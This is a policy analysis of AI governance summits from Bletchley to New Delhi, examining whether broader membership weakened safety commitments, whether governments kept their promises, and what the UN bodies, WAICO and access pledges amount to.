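| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 3 | Warning of catastrophic harm | Support for capacity-building |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 0 | General references to risk | Aim of bridging AI divides |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3 | Named dangerous abilities and a plan for thresholds | AI resources for small firms and universities, and joint research with developing countries |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 | 7 | None named | First priority, with a new platform |
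| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | 12 | None named | Affordable AI resources and a voluntary charter |

The New Delhi figure comes from the official list, which also includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to the 91 countries and organisations reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Published lists for Paris vary. The one used here has 57 countries, counting Estonia once although it appears twice, while the Law Gazette reported 60 national governments.

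### The New Delhi charter and commons

The New Delhi declaration refers to two voluntary, non-binding initiatives on access and safety. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. The Trusted AI Commons is a collection of technical tools, tests and good practices that anyone can use and adapt.

A country could endorse the declaration without promising to do anything under either initiative. The signatories "take note of" the charter and "recognize the development of" the commons. The declaration does not specify how much computing power anyone should provide, who should receive it or by when, so a government could turn down every request for chips without violating it.

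The commons could still be useful. A Kenyan hospital could take a test of medical answers from it, translate the questions into Kiswahili and run them on an open-weight model without asking permission. The commons would not give the hospital access to closed models or the computing power to run large open ones.

Companies' promises changed in a similar way. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider risks unmanageable, according to the UK government. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that a commitment made at the New Delhi summit instead concerned testing AI in underrepresented languages and cultures. Such tests could catch faults that harm ordinary users, but they would not determine when a company should stop developing a model that could help someone make a weapon.

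### Which promises governments kept

An outsider can check a promise only if it includes a definite action, and preferably a deadline.

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 | Kept, in Seoul |
| Seoul leaders: develop a network for the science of AI safety | Kept; the network has ten members, one of them African |
| Seoul ministers: aim for proposals on severe-risk thresholds before Paris | The Paris statement contains no thresholds |
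| Seoul companies: set thresholds for unmanageable risks | Twelve companies, not necessarily the same ones, published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Paris: start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on AI | Kept; the panel reported and the dialogue met in July 2026 |
| New Delhi: promote access through the charter | No amount or deadline to check |

Governments have generally kept their promises to hold meetings and create institutions, which cost little and do not stop anyone from building or selling AI. The plan for thresholds could have led to real limits, but the next summit's statement omits it. Ministers had described the plan only as an ambition, so they did not strictly break a promise.

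### The case that wider membership diluted safety

The case for dilution begins with how groups reach consensus. Suppose every government has the same small chance *p* of rejecting a strong sentence about severe risk, and that a single objection is enough to remove it. With *n* governments,

**chance that the sentence survives = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.**

If each government independently has a 2% chance of blocking a sentence, the sentence has a 57% chance of surviving with 28 governments, 17% with 87 and only 2% with all 193 UN members. Real governments often act in blocs, so their objections are not independent, but agreement still gets harder as more governments join. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) accepts that the inclusiveness that gives the UN process its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

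Governments' priorities also support the argument. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Cai and Guan also find that many developing countries worry less about frontier risks than about missing AI's benefits, so adding their governments to a meeting would probably change its agenda.

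However, a summit does not need every government to agree. The host can publish a statement and let each government decide whether to sign, as France did in Paris when the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A host that weakens the text is therefore choosing to do so to collect more signatures. The consensus problem is more serious at the UN, where a statement that only 60 governments support has much less value.

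### The case that the leading countries changed their minds

The Seoul texts don't fit well with the idea that including more countries simply weakens safety commitments. Within two days, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, agreed on more specific safety language than the leaders of ten rich countries did. Developing countries were therefore willing to sign a strong text, though they may not be why it was stronger, since ministers often fill in details that leaders leave out.

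Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley warning, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which omitted it. Newcomers cannot be solely responsible for the omission, because the 26 earlier signatories could have insisted on the warning or repeated it in a separate statement.

American policy changed between the Bletchley and Paris summits. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an order that included safety testing. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, three weeks before Paris, and his administration favoured deregulation and more computing power. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Cai and Guan note.

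The American refusal to sign in Paris fits this change. The United States gave no formal reason, but Vice President Vance told the summit that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A comment in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* summarises his main argument as a call to shift attention from safety to opportunity. Vance, speaking for the country with the largest lead, was therefore using the entrenchment argument against safety rules.

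The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It wanted more practical clarity on global governance and thought the statement did not address national security enough, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Taken at face value, this supports the dilution argument, because Britain refused a text it considered too weak. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on national security. The Oxford comment suggests that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States and preferred lighter regulation than the EU.

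Small groups of mostly rich countries have reduced their emphasis on safety too. The G7 countries created the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. They updated its reporting system in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the texts from their leaders' summit in June did not mention it. Later that month, the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. That group was only slightly larger than the one at Bletchley, but the United States was now leading it towards growth rather than safety.

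The access promises made at New Delhi are as weak as the text's references to security. If developing countries had traded safety for access, those promises should be stronger. It seems more likely that the text was written to be acceptable to everyone, including governments and companies that wanted few obligations on either safety or access.

American policy is only part of the explanation. After the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, the remaining countries could have agreed on stronger language but did not. France may have drafted the statement hoping to win American support, but it also had its own priorities. DW reported that President Macron told the summit he favoured cutting red tape, though he thought some regulation was necessary for trust. India also chose to organise its summit around AI's uses.

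Membership, hosts and American policy all changed between Seoul and Paris, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. A change among leading governments is the better explanation for the weaker safety commitments, given the Seoul statement, the behaviour of the Bletchley countries and the G7's silence. Wider membership probably contributed by giving hosts a reason to avoid anything that would lose them signatures.

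Those who want strong safety language can still form a separate group, as the supporters of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models did. Twenty-two leaders backed it at launch, representing about a quarter as many countries as signed at New Delhi, but a government can sign both.

### Who takes part

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven major governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul agreements. It found that 118 of the 193 UN members, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of these initiatives, while seven rich countries belonged to all of them.

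Participation has widened since then. The official New Delhi list includes Bhutan, Fiji, Gambia and Guyana, and the Global Dialogue was open to every UN member. But 106 UN members are missing from the New Delhi list. The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to 12 at New Delhi, still less than a quarter of the continent's 54 countries. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but not in New Delhi.

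Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. Cai and Guan argue that developing countries have the greatest voice in forums with the most legitimacy and the least binding power. In the UN General Assembly, Fiji and the United States each have one vote, but the resolutions are only recommendations. Much of the detailed work happens in technical standards bodies, where developing countries have few experts. Governments decide on export controls in still smaller groups, so a country could attend every AI summit without affecting the rules that determine which chips it can buy.

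### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and WAICO

The UN now has a scientific panel and a political forum on AI, and China is setting up an organisation of its own.

| Body | Who takes part | Stated aim on safety | Stated aim on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts from all UN regions | Assess evidence of risks | Assess who benefits and who can shape the technology |
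| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, plus companies, researchers and civil society | Discuss safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Discuss how to bridge the AI divide |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 countries at the signing | Guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | Bridge the digital divide and develop AI inclusively |

The panel's first findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

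The UN's scientific panel on AI included experts from every region and still raised severe risks. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel treated the divide just as seriously, defining it as a lack of capacity to influence AI's development as well as a lack of access to AI. UN News (2026) reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said AI would not close divides without institutions, skills and data.

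The panel may have been able to do this because its members serve as individuals and do not need their governments' approval. They also made no policy recommendations, since the co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel is therefore good evidence that experts from many countries can agree on the dangers, but weaker evidence that their governments would accept limits.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva days later. Secretary-General Guterres asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on children's safety and controls on autonomous weapons. The EU warned against a race to the bottom, while the American representative emphasised adoption and growth. In their summary, the co-chairs singled out child protection as a recurring theme. Countries may find it easier to agree on than frontier risk because nearly all of them already have laws to protect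 children.

WAICO is more openly concerned with development. Countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that ten are African. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

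WAICO's stated aims mention safety, but China's public description of them includes no test, threshold or limit. The organisation is too new to judge by its results. It could give poorer countries practical help that the summits have not provided, but it is based in Shanghai and China is its main sponsor, so China may also have a large influence over its agenda.

A country can join WAICO without siding with China. In June 2026, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, and three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. A middle-sized country can gain from both, at least while neither requires an exclusive commitment.

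### Pledges of money, compute and training

None of the summit texts promises a specific amount of money or computing power, or a specific number of training places. They also don't create a body to record what developing countries receive. Individual governments and companies have made more definite offers.

China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. If these were split evenly among 100 countries, each would get ten a year. Ten well-trained engineers a year could transform a small safety institute, but the number of places does not show how much anyone learns. A two-day seminar for officials and a two-year degree in machine learning could each count as one place.

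A simple measure of progress is

**delivery rate = amount delivered so far ÷ amount due by now.**

If China spread its places evenly, 2,000 would be due after two years. If 1,500 people had completed courses by then, the rate would be 75%. The same calculation is impossible for the New Delhi charter because it sets no deadlines.

Large sums can also make a summit's benefits look more widely shared than they are. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost from the summit at $200 billion. Commercial investment on that scale could greatly expand India's AI industry, but companies invest where they expect a profit, and Gambia or Nepal cannot draw on that money as they could on a shared fund.

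American public funding is much smaller and is not intended to buy servers for poor countries. In July 2026 the State Department invited applications for three agreements under Pax Silica, worth $1 million to $50 million each. Tanner and colleagues explain that the money is for a digital system that would speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Even the maximum total of $150 million would buy only 375 servers at $400,000 each.

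The UN is backed by more countries but has little money of its own to offer. The World Internet Conference notes that the Secretary-General has proposed ways to finance AI training and infrastructure through voluntary contributions. Cai and Guan recommend a dedicated international funding channel. Like the nuclear agency's aid programme, a voluntary fund would depend on what rich members chose to give.

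Delivery also has to continue after the money or equipment arrives. For computing power, the most useful figure would be the hours that people in the recipient country used, because chips can sit idle, and for money it would be the amount spent on working services. A government may not deliver what it planned even after setting money aside, as the unspent budget of India's AI mission shows.

### Four kinds of developing country

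Cai and Guan, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, divide governments in the Global South into four types, based on the country's capability (its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators) and the government's goals. In debates about including "the Global South", people often assume that these governments want the same things.

| Type | Examples | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
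| Development-first | Most African Union members | Use AI for goals such as health, education and farming |
| Rule-balancing | Members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Combine outside safety rules with flexibility at home |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Build their own technology and influence the rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific Island and Caribbean countries | Rely on frameworks from regional and international bodies |

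Countries differ greatly in capability. More than 95% of people in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia use the internet, compared with about 41% in Nigeria, 35% in Kenya and 32% in Rwanda. When the UAE asks for access to AI, it may mean hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but affordable connections and a model that works well in Kinyarwanda might help more people in Rwanda than chips would.

A single safety rule would therefore affect these countries differently. A low limit on training compute could obstruct India's plans to build its own models, but Fiji would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Fiji might benefit if the limit reduced the risk of cyberattacks, which it has few specialists to handle. Brazil might want a vote on how the limit worked, while a small island state might prefer a ready-made rule because it has no staff to write one.

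A government's type, such as development-first, does not reliably predict how worried it is about severe risk. Nigeria and Rwanda would both count as development-first, and both signed the Bletchley warning and the Seoul ministers' statement, but Nigeria also warned against giving in to "paranoia". A government's position can therefore change with its leaders or the occasion.

Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will form a united third bloc beside the United States and China. The more capable ones want to compete in industry and shape standards, while the least capable need infrastructure and finance. Joint negotiation also takes money and staff, and the countries that would gain most from it have the least to spare. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

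Whether adding developing countries strengthens or weakens a safety agreement depends on which countries join. Adding ten small states that fear cyberattacks could strengthen it, while adding one large state with plans for its own frontier models could make a compute limit impossible to agree on. The effect of adding rich countries also depends on which ones join.

### What would show that participation changes rules

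Cai and Guan argue that it is easy to list developing countries as signatories, but that real inclusion means enabling them to test models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and use computing power. These are good measures of whether a country has gained capability, but showing that its participation changed a rule requires evidence about how governments made that rule.

The most direct evidence would come from comparing successive drafts. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February 2026, more than a week before the New Delhi summit ended, is nearly identical to the final version, so the leaders and ministers who gathered there changed almost nothing. Developing countries may have influenced earlier drafts, but checking this would require negotiators to publish those drafts and each government's requests.

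A change in wording is also weaker evidence that a country's participation mattered than a change in what someone must do. If African governments asked Washington to accept security certificates from a regional body, and the next American export rule did so, their participation would probably have mattered. The evidence would be stronger if American officials had previously opposed the idea. Kenya's contribution of new tasks to the joint test of AI agents is a small example of participation changing more than wording.

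The argument that including more countries dilutes safety commitments would gain support if records showed that leading governments proposed a clause on severe risk and developing countries removed it. If the United States or China removed the clause while smaller countries defended it, the argument would fail for that agreement, however many countries took part.

The second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the next opportunity to find out. According to the Center on International Cooperation, its co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priorities for governing AI. Researchers could compare these with what each government requested beforehand. This may be their last chance, because the General Assembly has so far provided for no session after this one, although the scientific panel has a three-year term.
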